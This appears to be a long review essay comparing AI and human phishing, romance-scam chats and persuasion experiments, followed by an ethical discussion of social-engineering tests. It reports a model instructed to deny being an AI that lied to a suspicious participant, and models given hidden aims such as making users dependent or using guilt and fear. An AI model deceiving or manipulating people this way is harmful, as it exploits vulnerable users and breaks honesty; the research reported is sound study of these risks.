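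There is no sign that these well-documented people are simply more careful, at least in groups of about 180. Some employees at each level received a generic message instead, and the click rates for the two generic versions combined were 5.5%, 6.6% and 5.5%. Czybik and colleagues think that the models paraphrased too freely when they had a lot of material, which made the emails less specific to the person. Their measurements fit this explanation, since the main vocabulary barely overlapped with the recipient's profile in 70% of the emails to the best-documented group, compared with 65% and 62% in the other two. But these differences seem too small to explain why the click rate halves. Another possibility is that people with long public profiles are often senior academics, who already get so many conference invitations that one more doesn't interest them.

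Leaving out the best-documented group entirely raises the machine's rate to 12.4%, still only about half the human writer's, so that group doesn't account for the human lead. A stronger model might well have closed the gap, and the volunteer experiment gives some reason to expect this, but neither team tested it directly. Neither experiment used a model from 2026, so they can't show how today's best systems compare with an expert.

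### Who received the emails

The differences in authors and models help explain why the two experiments rank people and machines differently, but not why the rates in one are so much higher than in the other. That gap has more to do with the recipients.

Heiding and colleagues recruited their volunteers through a flyer or a mailing-list message and told them to expect emails based on the information they gave. An email about research in their field was close to what they had signed up for. Some said afterwards that they had clicked because they were looking for a job or applying to similar programmes. The employees had not volunteered, were used to phishing exercises, and had been told in a briefing before this one to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them.

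The generic messages give a rough idea of how much this matters, since they got three times as many clicks from the volunteers as from the employees. The comparison is imprecise because only three volunteers (12%) clicked. Heiding and colleagues had expected less than 5%.

Many recipients may never have seen the emails. Only 60 of the 101 volunteers showed any activity after signing up, which Heiding and colleagues define as claiming the gift card within a week or clicking on the link. They suggest that the click rate among people who read their email could be higher than 54%. That is plausible, but everyone who clicked counts as active by definition, so dividing by 60 would exaggerate the rate. Some of the employees' addresses probably belonged to people who were on holiday or had left.

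The 54% figure comes from volunteers who were expecting the tailored emails they received, so it would be a mistake to cite it as the share of people who fall for AI phishing.

The German headline finding, that machine personalisation almost triples the click rate, also needs adjusting. The 3.9% click rate for generic messages comes mostly from employees the system could not have sent a tailored email, because it had found nothing about them online. Among employees who did have public information, 32 of the 547 who received a generic message clicked (5.9%). Those who received a machine-personalised email were about 1.8 times as likely to click as this group.

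The messages also differed in topic. The generic ones were a password reset and a survey invitation, while the personalised ones concerned conferences, collaborations and other academic business. Two generic password emails sent to different groups of staff at the same university in 2024 had rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. Topic might explain part of the remaining difference, though probably not all of it.

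### Earlier and larger comparisons

Before the volunteer experiment, a team that also included Heiding tested phishing emails on 112 people in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023). Human writers produced some of the emails using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making deceptive emails look credible and relevant. Other emails came from GPT-4 alone or from GPT-4 combined with those rules, and a control group got known phishing emails. Czybik and colleagues report click rates of up to 44% for the GPT-4 emails and up to 79% for the human ones.

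The later result of 54% each is weak evidence that the machine caught up with people within about a year, because the gap in click rates closed mostly through a 25-point fall in the human figure. Human writers had surely not got that much worse in a year. Different emails and different volunteers are the likelier explanation, and they could have moved the machine's figure just as easily. The machine probably did get better, and Heiding and colleagues offer some further evidence of this. By their own assessment, 25% of its emails needed no changes in 2023, compared with 71% in 2024.

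Larger studies have compared generic messages, where everyone in a group gets the same text. According to a summary by Czybik and colleagues, Bethany and colleagues found that machine-written emails could match those written by communications professionals in a test on 9,129 people at a university. The test used lateral phishing, which appears to come from inside the recipient's own organisation. Weinz and colleagues sent emails to 36,699 people in three organisations. In some cases, particularly in smaller companies, more than 30% of recipients clicked on the machine-written messages, which sometimes did better than traditional phishing. The German experiment fits this pattern, with 3.7% for the machine's generic message and 4.1% for the human one.

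When everyone receives the same phishing message, it seems to matter little whether a person or a model wrote it. This isn't surprising, since a model can produce several candidates and a person can choose the best, which is how Czybik and colleagues made their generic machine message. In a recent experiment, human writers had their clearest lead when they had to read about each recipient and decide what would interest that person.

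### Against novices

*Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study from Brigham Young University, compared text messages by GPT-4 with messages by students who had no experience of phishing and little time. The students were a less demanding benchmark than senior security researchers, but most people who write phishing messages are not senior security researchers either. GPT-4 and the students worked from the same simple instructions, which contained facts the targets had supplied about their job, their hobbies or something they had posted online.

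Twenty-five targets each ranked 12 messages written for them and marked the point in the ranking above which they would click. They said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students'. With so few targets, this difference could easily be due to chance. Messages about work did significantly better than messages about hobbies or social media posts, so the topic may have mattered more than the author.

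The targets also guessed whether a person or GPT-4 had written each message, and they did no better than chance. Software could tell the two sets apart by their wording, but someone in Marta's position, reading one message on her phone, doesn't have that help. If having a human author makes any moral difference to her, she can't see that difference in the text.

The machines in these experiments plausibly wrote about as well as a competent person. They roughly matched novices and people writing a single text for a whole group, but did worse than an expert who tailored each email. This interpretation is tentative because the models differed so much between experiments. Still, nothing in the results suggests that machines had an ability to influence recipients that skilled people lack. On the present evidence, any argument that automated spear phishing is worse than the human kind would have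 to rest on something other than the persuasiveness of the individual email.

If a swindler writes no better than the students, a model may both save him time and make each of his messages more convincing. Someone who writes badly in the target's language would presumably gain the most.

### Whether more personal detail helps

The Brigham Young team also looked more closely at personalisation in *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026). They had 180 working adults in the United States describe their jobs, and GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each person. Two emails mentioned only the workplace, two added the person's name and job title, two more added their responsibilities, and the last two added a colleague and a shared project. The participants knew that every message was simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each was from 0 to 100 and chose whether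 they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it.

Each added level of detail raised the rating by an average of 2.40 points, so the most personal emails scored about seven points higher than the least personal ones. That is a modest gain for knowing someone's colleagues and projects. The effect on what people said they would do was more noticeable. The odds of choosing to open the link rose by 28% per level, roughly doubling from the first level to the last.

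Details helped when they matched the participant's role and routine. They made people suspicious when they were wrong or vague, or when such a request would normally have come through another channel. The participants had supplied the facts themselves, so many of the mistakes were presumably in what the model added. A system that gathers facts from the web can make more kinds of mistakes, and sometimes profiles the wrong person. Such errors may be another reason the German system did worst with the people it had the most information about, but nobody has checked those emails for them.

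Among participants who would not have opened the link, emails that were more personal led to fewer reports and more deletions. A report can warn a whole organisation, while deleting a message protects only its recipient. If people behave this way with real emails, a tailored message that fails to fool its recipient may still help the operator, because others are less likely to be warned. However, participants could choose only one action and had no real employer to report to.

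The study has no human-written emails, so it can't show whether a person would have used the same details better. The researchers had also told participants what they were looking at, and rating a known deception is a different task from noticing one during a working day.

### What real attackers produce

All these emails came from researchers who checked their systems and wanted them to work. Security companies see the emails criminals send, and some are surprisingly bad. *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026), a 4 December post by Proofpoint, which sells email security, contrasts the hype about AI-assisted attackers with a reality it calls "much sloppier".

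*Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports examples that Selena Larson, one of the company's researchers, had given at a conference in Dublin three weeks earlier. A criminal group that Proofpoint calls TA4903 used to impersonate US government bodies with some skill. Since the group started using AI, the text of its emails often doesn't match the subject line or the attachment, and sometimes there is no text. The group now builds its fake websites with AI coding tools, and they look so alike that they are easier to recognise. Larson also thinks perfect spelling can make a message less believable, because real people often write carelessly.

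Even the weakest model can write something, so a blank email suggests that nobody looked at the emails before they went out. Heiding and colleagues needed about a minute to check an email that turned out to be fine, so anyone who had looked at a few samples would have found the problem almost at once. These cases are better evidence about how attackers supervise their systems than about how well models write.

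A vendor's account also warrants caution. A month before the Dublin talk, The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) presented the same company's description of AI-written phishing that evades the familiar warning signs, along with the company's method of detecting it. Both descriptions could be accurate, since some attackers are careful and others aren't. But a company that sells protection can use both alarming findings and the reassuring finding that established defences still work. Neither description includes click rates to compare with those from the experiments.

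Sloppy cases are also the easiest to identify. Sophos' *AI セキュリティ 2026 年版* (2026), the Japanese edition of a report by another security company, notes that it remains hard to prove that attackers used AI, and that in many incidents the available data show no trace of it. A good machine-written email looks like a good human-written one, so investigators tend to notice AI mainly when it writes badly. Bad emails therefore probably make up a larger share of known cases than of all cases.

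The vendors agree more about how criminals use these tools. In its English edition, Sophos (2026) describes AI as adding scale and better language to deceptions that already worked. A year earlier, the security firm Intel 471 found that most attackers still relied on ready-made phishing kits and used AI mainly to draft and translate text (reported in TechCentral.ie, 2025). If that is still broadly true, few criminals run anything like the systems in the two experiments, and those click rates show what a careful operator could achieve rather than what is typical.

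### What a click measures

Clicking a link in a phishing email doesn't show that someone believed the message. Czybik and colleagues invited employees who had clicked to fill in a questionnaire, and 19 people who had received a machine-personalised email answered the part about its style. On average, they leaned towards agreeing that they had suspected something was wrong. They reported little pressure, and curiosity was the strongest motive among those who gave one. Nineteen people out of 330 may not be typical, and people may be reluctant to admit they were fooled. Still, some of the clicks probably came from people who had doubts but wanted to see what was behind the link.

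After clicking a phishing link, the target still has to enter a password, install something or pay. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often this happens. To calculate profits, they borrowed figures from marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. Even at the top of that range, fewer than one click in twelve would lead to a loss. They point out that the real figure could be higher, because someone who believed the message may also believe the page, or lower, because the page may make people suspicious.

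The gap between human-written and machine-written emails may also differ between clicks and actual losses. If the German researcher's emails were convincing enough that the people who clicked also trusted whatever came next, while many of the machine's clicks came from curiosity, the human lead would be larger in losses than in clicks. The reverse is also possible. The experiments can't show which is true, because they stopped at the click to avoid collecting real passwords or money.

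The Brigham Young studies are less direct evidence of harm, because they recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. People looking for deception may be more careful than usual, but they also know that choosing the link has no consequences for them.

Not clicking is just as ambiguous. The recipient may have recognised the phishing attempt and reported it, deleted the message without much thought, or never opened it. Click rates treat all three the same, though only reporting helps protect other recipients.

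More importantly for the ethical question, a click rate measures how well a campaign works for its operator. Suppose Marta opens an email that mentions her mother's hospice, realises it is fake and deletes it. Someone or something has searched through her family's affairs and tried to use her grief, and she may be upset for the rest of the day. The statistics record only that she didn't click, as they would for a colleague who was on holiday. Another colleague, who clicked out of curiosity, closed the page and forgot about it, counts as a success. Equal click rates would therefore not show that a human and an automated campaign had wronged people equally.

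The click rates also don't show who clicked. Heiding and colleagues left differences between kinds of recipients to future studies, and Czybik and colleagues analysed clicks only in aggregate, to protect employees from any consequences at work. Most people would think a campaign that caught mostly people who were ill, frightened or recently bereaved was worse than one that caught people more or less at random, but both could have a click rate of 10%.

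A click also shows only how someone reacted to a single message. A scammer after a lonely person's savings may write every evening for weeks before asking for anything, and may send no links in that time.

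## Machines and people compared in conversation

A scammer who writes every evening can use what he learns from each reply. He can reassure a target who hesitates, or ask the next day about a sick child she mentioned. Researchers can't tell from single emails whether a machine does this as well as a person, so they have studied both in real conversations. One of these experiments imitates a scam closely but has only 22 participants. The others have hundreds or thousands, and mostly test attempts to change participants' minds about politics, quiz questions or money.

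### Seven days with a disguised model

Gressel and colleagues began with 36 volunteers from a university community and its contacts. Four took part in a pilot, and ten of the other 32 dropped out for lack of time or interest, which left 22. The volunteers believed the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would text two people, each for at least 15 minutes a day. One of the two was a language model instructed to deny being one. Both partners followed a week-long plan based on scammers' playbooks, starting with small talk and moving on to more personal subjects. On the seventh day, each asked the participant to install a harmless phone app, which stood in for the fake investment platform a scammer would recommend.

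To measure trust, the team adapted established psychological questionnaires. Participants completed one set for each partner, rating statements from 1 to 5, before they learned that one partner was a machine. Some statements concerned reliability, such as whether the partner would keep a promise. Others concerned emotional trust, such as whether the participant could confide in the partner or would worry that the partner might use hurt feelings against them. A third group covered comfort with sharing personal details online, and a fourth the sense of connection. The team averaged all the ratings into an overall score.

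The model's overall score was higher (p = 0.007). If the two partners had been equally trusted, a gap at least this large would appear in about seven of every thousand such experiments. Every participant rated both partners, so the result doesn't depend on some people being more trusting than others. The evidence was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and connection (p = 0.020). The model also scored higher on reliability (p = 0.076) and online trust (p = 0.085), but chance could more easily explain those gaps. A high score isn't by itself a sign of harm, since one of the statements was that talking to the partner made the participant feel less lonely, which people also hope for from honest friends.

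About 46% of the 22 participants (ten people) installed the model's app and 18% (four people) installed the human's. Each participant received both requests, so whether chance could explain the difference depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the model's, six people installed only the model's app and none installed only the human's, and an exact test gives p = 0.03. If no one installed both, the same test gives p = 0.18.

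The two partners also recommended different apps under different pretexts. The model recommended a productivity app that its persona had claimed, two days earlier, to have helped improve, while the human partner recommended a puzzle app. Some participants may have had more use for the productivity app. Participants also knew that both partners belonged to the study team, so installing an app meant trusting a university project as well as a new acquaintance.

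The human partners came from the university and had six hours of training. Real scammers have months of practice, and many work under threat, so Gressel and colleagues regard their human results as a low estimate of what a syndicate can do. The p-values account for chance differences between participants, but not for the possibility that other human partners would have done better.

Participants sent roughly 70% to 80% of their messages to the model. Several praised it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". The model's stamina may explain this more than its skill does. The team had freed the human partners from competing duties, but someone who chats as part of a job can hardly match a system that answers within minutes from morning to night and never gets bored. The experiment is good evidence that a model can keep up a false friendship with educated adults for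 a week, and that they may prefer it to a briefly trained person. It tells us little about the size of that advantage, or about what either partner could achieve with real money at stake.

### Against people who wanted to win

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by paying the human persuaders for success. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and were rewarded for correct answers. Some worked alone. The rest chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, at random. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

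They followed Claude's suggestion 67.5% of the time and the human's 59.9%. Both figures exaggerate the effect of the persuasion, because people would often have chosen the suggested answer anyway. The share of correct answers shows better what the persuaders added:

| | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% correct | 62.4% correct |
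| Claude | 82.4% correct | 55.1% correct |
| Nobody (quiz takers working alone) | 70.2% correct | 70.2% correct |

Compliance with Claude started about 13 points higher than compliance with the human persuaders, but it fell by about a point with each quiz question while compliance with the humans held steady. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After people had stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed it 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. A similar experience with a human persuader made no clear difference.

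A long automated scam may still not give itself away over time, because the WhatsApp participants were more forgiving than the quiz takers. When the agent forgot someone's name or introduced itself a second time, a casual apology was enough. Unlike someone chatting with a new friend, the quiz takers had been warned that their partner might mislead them, and each question gave them a fresh chance to check.

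A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not clearly beat the human persuaders overall (62.6% against 59.3%), but it was better at misleading people. This comparison is less direct because the human figures came from the earlier experiment.

The persuaders in the quiz had an incentive but no particular skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, ordinary people moved participants 4.7 points towards the persuader's side, tournament winners 7.2 points and debaters 8.3. The models moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did, although the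 debaters had helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The team then let 43 of the debaters practise against the model and see what it would have written in their place. Their score rose to 9.7 points, an improvement that may be due to chance, but was still 4.1 points below the model's. Debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about a minute and a half to write each one, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. The gap closed when a model had to write at human speed and length. Its difference from the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better. This narrow interval comes close to showing that people and machines were equally good, which the phishing experiment, with 101 volunteers, could not have done.

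In political argument, models seem to win mainly because they can write more. That can't explain the WhatsApp result, because the agent there wrote short messages and waited before sending them. It may have won because it was constantly attentive, or because its human rivals were inexperienced.

The models' advantage extends beyond changing opinions. In a final experiment, Hackenburg's team found AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But this advantage may not carry over to other tasks. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation between studies to context, and in some earlier comparisons models did not outperform people.

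Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had earlier compared persuasion techniques in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, testing 19 models with 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

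The models' claims were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on giving information, the share of its claims that checkers rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Yet telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims, and a reader who receives two dozen claims in ten minutes cannot sort the true ones from the false.

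### How much personal data adds

In most of this research, personalisation means giving the model facts about someone before the conversation starts. The best-known result in its favour comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), which studied debates on contested issues. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) summarises the study as finding that GPT-4 out-persuaded human debaters in roughly two-thirds of trials when it had demographic information about its opponent. That figure mixes the effect of the data with the effect of using a model instead of a person. Separating them requires comparing the same model with and without the data.

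*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) summarises a series of experiments by Lin and colleagues. In the first three, chatbots tailored political arguments to participants' stated preferences, and a later analysis identified tailoring as the most effective strategy. In the fourth, some participants talked to a chatbot that did not tailor its arguments, and the researchers found no significant difference between the tailored and untailored versions.

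In the 76,977-person project, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that personalisation had a small effect. They tried three methods, using people's initial opinions, their own explanations of those opinions and, in some versions, details such as age and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. The instruction to use facts added about five times as much.

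Adapting to people may still matter, because a model that knows nothing about someone beforehand can respond to what they write. If a woman says she opposes a farm subsidy because of what happened to her brother's farm, the "unpersonalised" model can address that in its next message. The 0.43 points measure only the added effect of giving the model information about the person in advance. In the same project, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model in one test, and 52% more persuasive in another. Some of the difference may come from adaptation, but a nine-minute conversation also contains more arguments than a single message, and nobody separated the two effects.

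Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, had 240 people rank three pharmaceutical shares, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The evidence and the order of the argument were the same for everyone. For some participants the AI framed its arguments around their circumstances and values, and for some it matched its style to their personality. Matching the style made no reliable difference. Tailoring the arguments raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's recommendation.

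Yazan and colleagues found the reverse. They asked 407 people whether a fictional city should follow its experts' advice on a flood-protection budget, then had an assistant argue against the experts. The assistant was most persuasive when it used a neutral tone and did not tailor its arguments. It was less persuasive when it explained the same points through the participant's job or hobby, or when it added praise and emojis, but doing both made it about as persuasive as the neutral, untailored version. None of these variations detectably changed how many people reversed their decision.

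*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments on donation appeals, both using single messages rather than conversations. Personalised messages raised more than generic ones in only one experiment, and messages tailored to the wrong kind of recipient did worse in both. Similarly, mistaken details made people suspicious in the phishing studies.

The new experiments don't settle the matter, and *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026) still describes the evidence as divided. Part of the disagreement probably comes from using one word for different things. Studies with very large samples have found that knowing someone's age and party adds little to a good political argument. An analogy with someone's hobby may be a distraction. But a person's attitude to risk is relevant to which shares they should buy, so tailoring an argument to it can make the argument more relevant. That would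 explain the share-ranking result, but the result comes from one experiment with 60 people in each group, and the true effect on the odds could be anything from a 23% increase to more than a tripling.

Participants in Rahman and colleagues' study noticed the tailoring and said they felt more influenced by it, but they didn't rate the AI as more correct or more trustworthy. In the WhatsApp experiment, trust and compliance were both higher for the model. *Sensed but Not Told*, however, reviews charity conversations in which changes in an agent's style altered trust without consistently altering donations. Trust is therefore an unreliable guide to what someone will do, and a campaign can change people's decisions without making them think better of the adviser.

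### Two things that adapting can mean

Suppose the hospice replaces its letter to Marta with a chat system, and she writes that she can't spare fifty pounds this month. One system treats this as a reason to suggest a smaller gift, or to thank her and stop there. Another treats it as a sign that its current approach isn't working, and brings up the nurse who sat with her mother. Both have adapted to what she said. Either conversation counts as a success in the statistics if she eventually gives fifty pounds, and the first counts as a failure if the system accepts that she can't afford it.

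A system that responds to Marta's reasons can change or drop its request, while one that is looking for a way around them changes only how it makes the request.

Honest advocates, however, also have fixed aims. A canvasser doesn't usually switch parties when she hears a good objection, and voters don't expect her to. She can still answer the objection truthfully, admit what she can't answer, and leave the voter to decide. A fixed aim is more troubling when the speaker poses as an adviser, because people who ask for advice believe their circumstances will affect the answer.

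In the share-ranking experiment, Rahman and colleagues assigned the AI's recommendation in advance, whatever the participant's values or first choice. The AI might therefore tell two equally cautious people that different rankings suited their caution. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of tailoring, and it was harmless because several rankings were defensible. A financial adviser who worked this way would use what clients said about themselves only to sell them a product he had already picked.

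Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also searched more directly for what makes people yield. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change the participant's opinion. In some conversations, the system drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change it most. With openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Klenk's account treats indifference to reasons as the mark of manipulation, which makes this system about as clear a case of manipulation as one could build. Yet the replies it selected also contained more factual claims, so it resembles a politician who gives voters arguments only because they win votes.

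The quiz comes closest to showing how far persuasion depends on good reasons, because every question has a right answer. A persuader who could use only sound arguments would help people towards the truth and seldom mislead them. Compared with people who worked alone, people made about 41% fewer errors when Claude argued for the right answer, and gave about 22% fewer correct answers when it argued for the wrong one. For human persuaders the figures were 26% and 11%. Both were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, but both could also persuade people of the wrong one. Outside a quiz there is usually no answer key, and a compliance rate combines persuasion towards right answers with persuasion towards wrong ones.

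In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to measure persuasive methods and their results separately. They had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India consider public policies, investments or food supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The researchers instructed one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, and another not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to a person, so the experiment can't show whether human persuaders would have done better or worse.

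In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when its instructions called for them, and 8.8% when they didn't. Both versions changed people's minds more than the cards did, but the team found no significant difference between the two, even though one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. In the investment task, however, the manipulative instructions were better at strengthening opinions people already held, and in the supplement task they were better at reversing people's preferences.

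People were less likely to move toward the model's position when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it disparaged outsiders or raised doubts about their surroundings. These are only correlations, so they don't show that guilt is ineffective. The model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, as the fundraiser might with Marta.

Reading the transcripts instead of counting the results doesn't solve the problem. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some cases the researchers had given it a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. They then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasive language. Only one of the scores was related to how far people's beliefs moved, and only weakly. Detecting manipulative language is still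 useful, as the paper notes, because someone can receive a manipulative message without being swayed by it. But subtle steering can also succeed without any wording that a detector would flag. A chatbot could offer a lonely user sympathy and then, in the same warm tone, either encourage them to call a friend or invite them to confide only in it.

One of the WhatsApp participants briefly suspected that her partner was an AI because his answers were so kind, and asked whether he was using one to write to her. The agent replied that it was typing between work projects, and she believed it. She had good reason to ask, but the reply was closely tailored to her doubt and meant only to dispel it.

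## Judgement about the individual target

The WhatsApp agent recognised that its partner had doubts and answered them with a lie. A person in its place could have seen them, decided that the deception had gone far enough and told her the truth. Much of the case against automating social engineering depends on the possibility that a person would stop in this way.

Shelby Dacko makes test calls for Social-Engineer, a company that other firms hire to deceive their staff by phone and email. Her job is to collect "flags", pieces of information that employees shouldn't give away. In an article published by Social-Engineer, she says she sometimes reaches people who are "having a really bad day". She then concentrates on making them feel better, and the flags "become secondary".

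Her account includes most of the steps in situational judgement. She notices that something is wrong, weighs it against the reasons for the test, and softens her approach. She doesn't stop, because the person is still her target and she feels she must follow through, but another tester might end the call. People can fail at any of these steps. A tester might hear that someone is upset and wrongly decide it doesn't matter, or decide to stop and then carry on because the client is listening.

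Formosa, Wilson and Richards (2021), in *A principlist framework for cybersecurity ethics*, borrow a similar division of ethical expertise from research on moral development: sensitivity (recognising a moral issue), judgement (deciding what it requires), action (doing it) and focus (giving morality priority). Focus explains why Dacko would bother with the other three even though her job is to collect flags.

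Dacko's account appears on a page that also advertises the company's services, so we can't use it to judge how often testers behave like this. But at least one working tester considers holding back part of doing the job well.

### Its place in the ethics of social engineering

In *Necessity for Ethics in Social Engineering Research*, Mouton, Malan and colleagues (2015) judge ten cases of non-malicious social engineering by three moral theories. Under their duty-based test, an attacker may do to people only what they have consented to, and a single lie makes the whole attack wrong. The consequence-based test is whether the majority of society gains. The virtue-based test is whether onlookers who accept the ethical codes of two professional bodies for engineers and computer scientists would think well of the person responsible.

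The three theories agree on five of the ten cases. The consequence-based theory permits seven and the duty-based theory only two, both of which concern reporting a test's results honestly. In one disputed case, a tester picks an employee on the minimum wage and, in return for information, offers far more than the employee earns. This is wrong under the duty-based and virtue-based theories. The consequence-based theory permits it as long as the employer doesn't unfairly dismiss the employee, because the employee will be more alert in future and can warn colleagues.

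Apart from the low wage, none of these verdicts depends on anything about the employee. If the employee is about to be evicted, the harm may be much greater and a consequentialist ought to count it, but someone has to find out about the eviction first. *Social Engineering from a Normative Ethics Perspective*, an earlier paper by the same group (Mouton, Malan and Venter), shows how easily this reasoning can overlook the individual. It approves of giving employers the names of staff who fell for a test, on the grounds that the organisation will be better off whether it trains or dismisses them.

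In another of the ten cases, Australian radio presenters made a prank call to hospital staff, and a nurse they had fooled later died by suicide. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the call would probably have done more good than harm if she had lived, and that her death made it clearly wrong. A consequentialist could reply that the presenters should have gone by the risks they could foresee. Either way, the presenters could hardly have learned how she would react by listening more carefully during a short call, so situational judgement can't prevent every serious harm.

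Formosa and colleagues cite the 2015 paper as an example of applying the major ethical theories directly to cases. They object that it is far from clear how to get from an abstract theory to a concrete decision. They prefer to balance five principles case by case: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, justice, and being open and accountable. They expect written guidelines to help with this reasoning but not replace it.

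Virtue ethics gives judgement a larger role when it starts from Aristotle instead of a professional code. Joseph Hatfield takes this approach to authorised tests. He sees employees as members of larger communities that they have some obligation to help flourish. He concludes that a tester may manipulate an employee who hasn't consented if taking part can reasonably be seen as the employee's obligation and the results are essential to the larger community. He adds that the methods must be moderate, testers must reduce the harm and seek some consent where they can, and their firms must train them in ethics.

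For Aristotle, what counts as moderate depends on the person and the occasion, and finding it takes practical wisdom. Pressure that is moderate with one of Marta's colleagues may be excessive with Marta in the month after a funeral. Hatfield's account permits more than the duty test does, but it also requires more of the person deciding. Marta might still doubt that she owes it to anyone to be lied to at work, and a routine phishing test hardly seems essential to a community's flourishing.

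The *Social Engineering Code of Ethics*, written by Chris Hadnagy, chief executive of the company Social-Engineer, requires testers to reject any part of a job that may make a target feel vulnerable. It also forbids them to threaten people or make them uncomfortable "unless specified by a client due to unique needs and testing environment". This exception is troubling because it lets the client waive a protection that exists for the employee. The last of the code's eleven points is the company's motto, "Leave others feeling better for having met you." A firm can follow most of the code while planning a test, but following the motto requires paying attention to how a particular person feels.

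Penetration testers, who test organisations' security by attacking it, differ over how much to settle before a job begins. Faily, McAlaney and Iacob interviewed eight of them for *Ethical Dilemmas and Dimensions in Penetration Testing*. One approach was to structure a job so carefully that no ethical problems should come up during it, though this runs into trouble when the job changes partway through. Another was to decide along the way, using a common sense that junior testers pick up by watching senior ones, but they can pick up bad habits the same way. Some interviewees or their firms avoided social engineering altogether because they feared people would see it as unethical.

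An operator who automates a campaign has to rely mostly on the first approach, since nobody is there to decide along the way.

### The argument from lost judgement

The worry about automation can be set out as an argument:

Premise 1: Whether it is permissible to deceive or press a person depends on circumstances that nobody can list completely in advance.

Premise 2: A human dealing with one target can notice those circumstances and hold back.

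Premise 3: An automated campaign fixes its treatment of everyone beforehand, and adapts only to what works.

Conclusion: An automated campaign will treat some people as a conscientious human would not.

Suppose Marta's university commissions an authorised test, and one of the pretexts is a query about family leave. Most employees who get it see routine administration. But Marta took family leave in the spring to sit with her mother in the hospice, and now she is told that something is wrong with her record.

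If a tester phones her with the query, she may say, her voice shaking, that the leave was for her mother's last two weeks. A conscientious tester would drop the subject, tell her that nothing is wrong and take her off the list. If an automated system emails her the same query, she may reply with the same explanation. A system instructed to continue until she clicks or refuses would probably offer condolences and ask her again to follow the link.

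The conclusion is only that this will happen to some people. It assumes that someone in Marta's position is among the targets, which is almost certain in a large campaign.

The contrast between a human tester and a machine depends on the tester hearing from Marta. If a human tester emails the query and Marta deletes it and goes for a walk to compose herself, the tester has no more information than a machine would. In a campaign that sends each target only one email, someone can notice her grief only beforehand, while researching her or choosing the pretext.

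### Whether anyone can list the circumstances

One way to resist the first premise is to write a better list. In *Refining the PoinTER human firewall pentesting*, Archibald and Renaud (2019) reviewed the research to compile the tests organisations ought to run on their staff, and screened the techniques against ethical principles. A university could add a rule about bereavement that requires the personnel department to give the testers the names of everyone who has taken family leave this year, and the testers to leave those people out.

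This would spare Marta, but the security team would have to learn something about her private life. It would not spare a colleague whose closest friend has just died, or another who had a miscarriage and told nobody at work. It would also exclude people who took leave for a happy reason, such as a new baby. The university could add more rules, but each would require it to know more about its staff.

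Alternatively, the university could cover all these cases with one short rule, written in advance, that testers must stop if the person seems distressed. But someone still has to tell distress from irritation or a bad phone line, and judgements like this are a large part of what the list was meant to replace. The first premise is therefore easier to defend as the claim that no list, however good, can be applied without judgement. Faily and colleagues similarly worry that professional codes can give the false impression that behaving ethically is just a matter of finding the right directive and following it.

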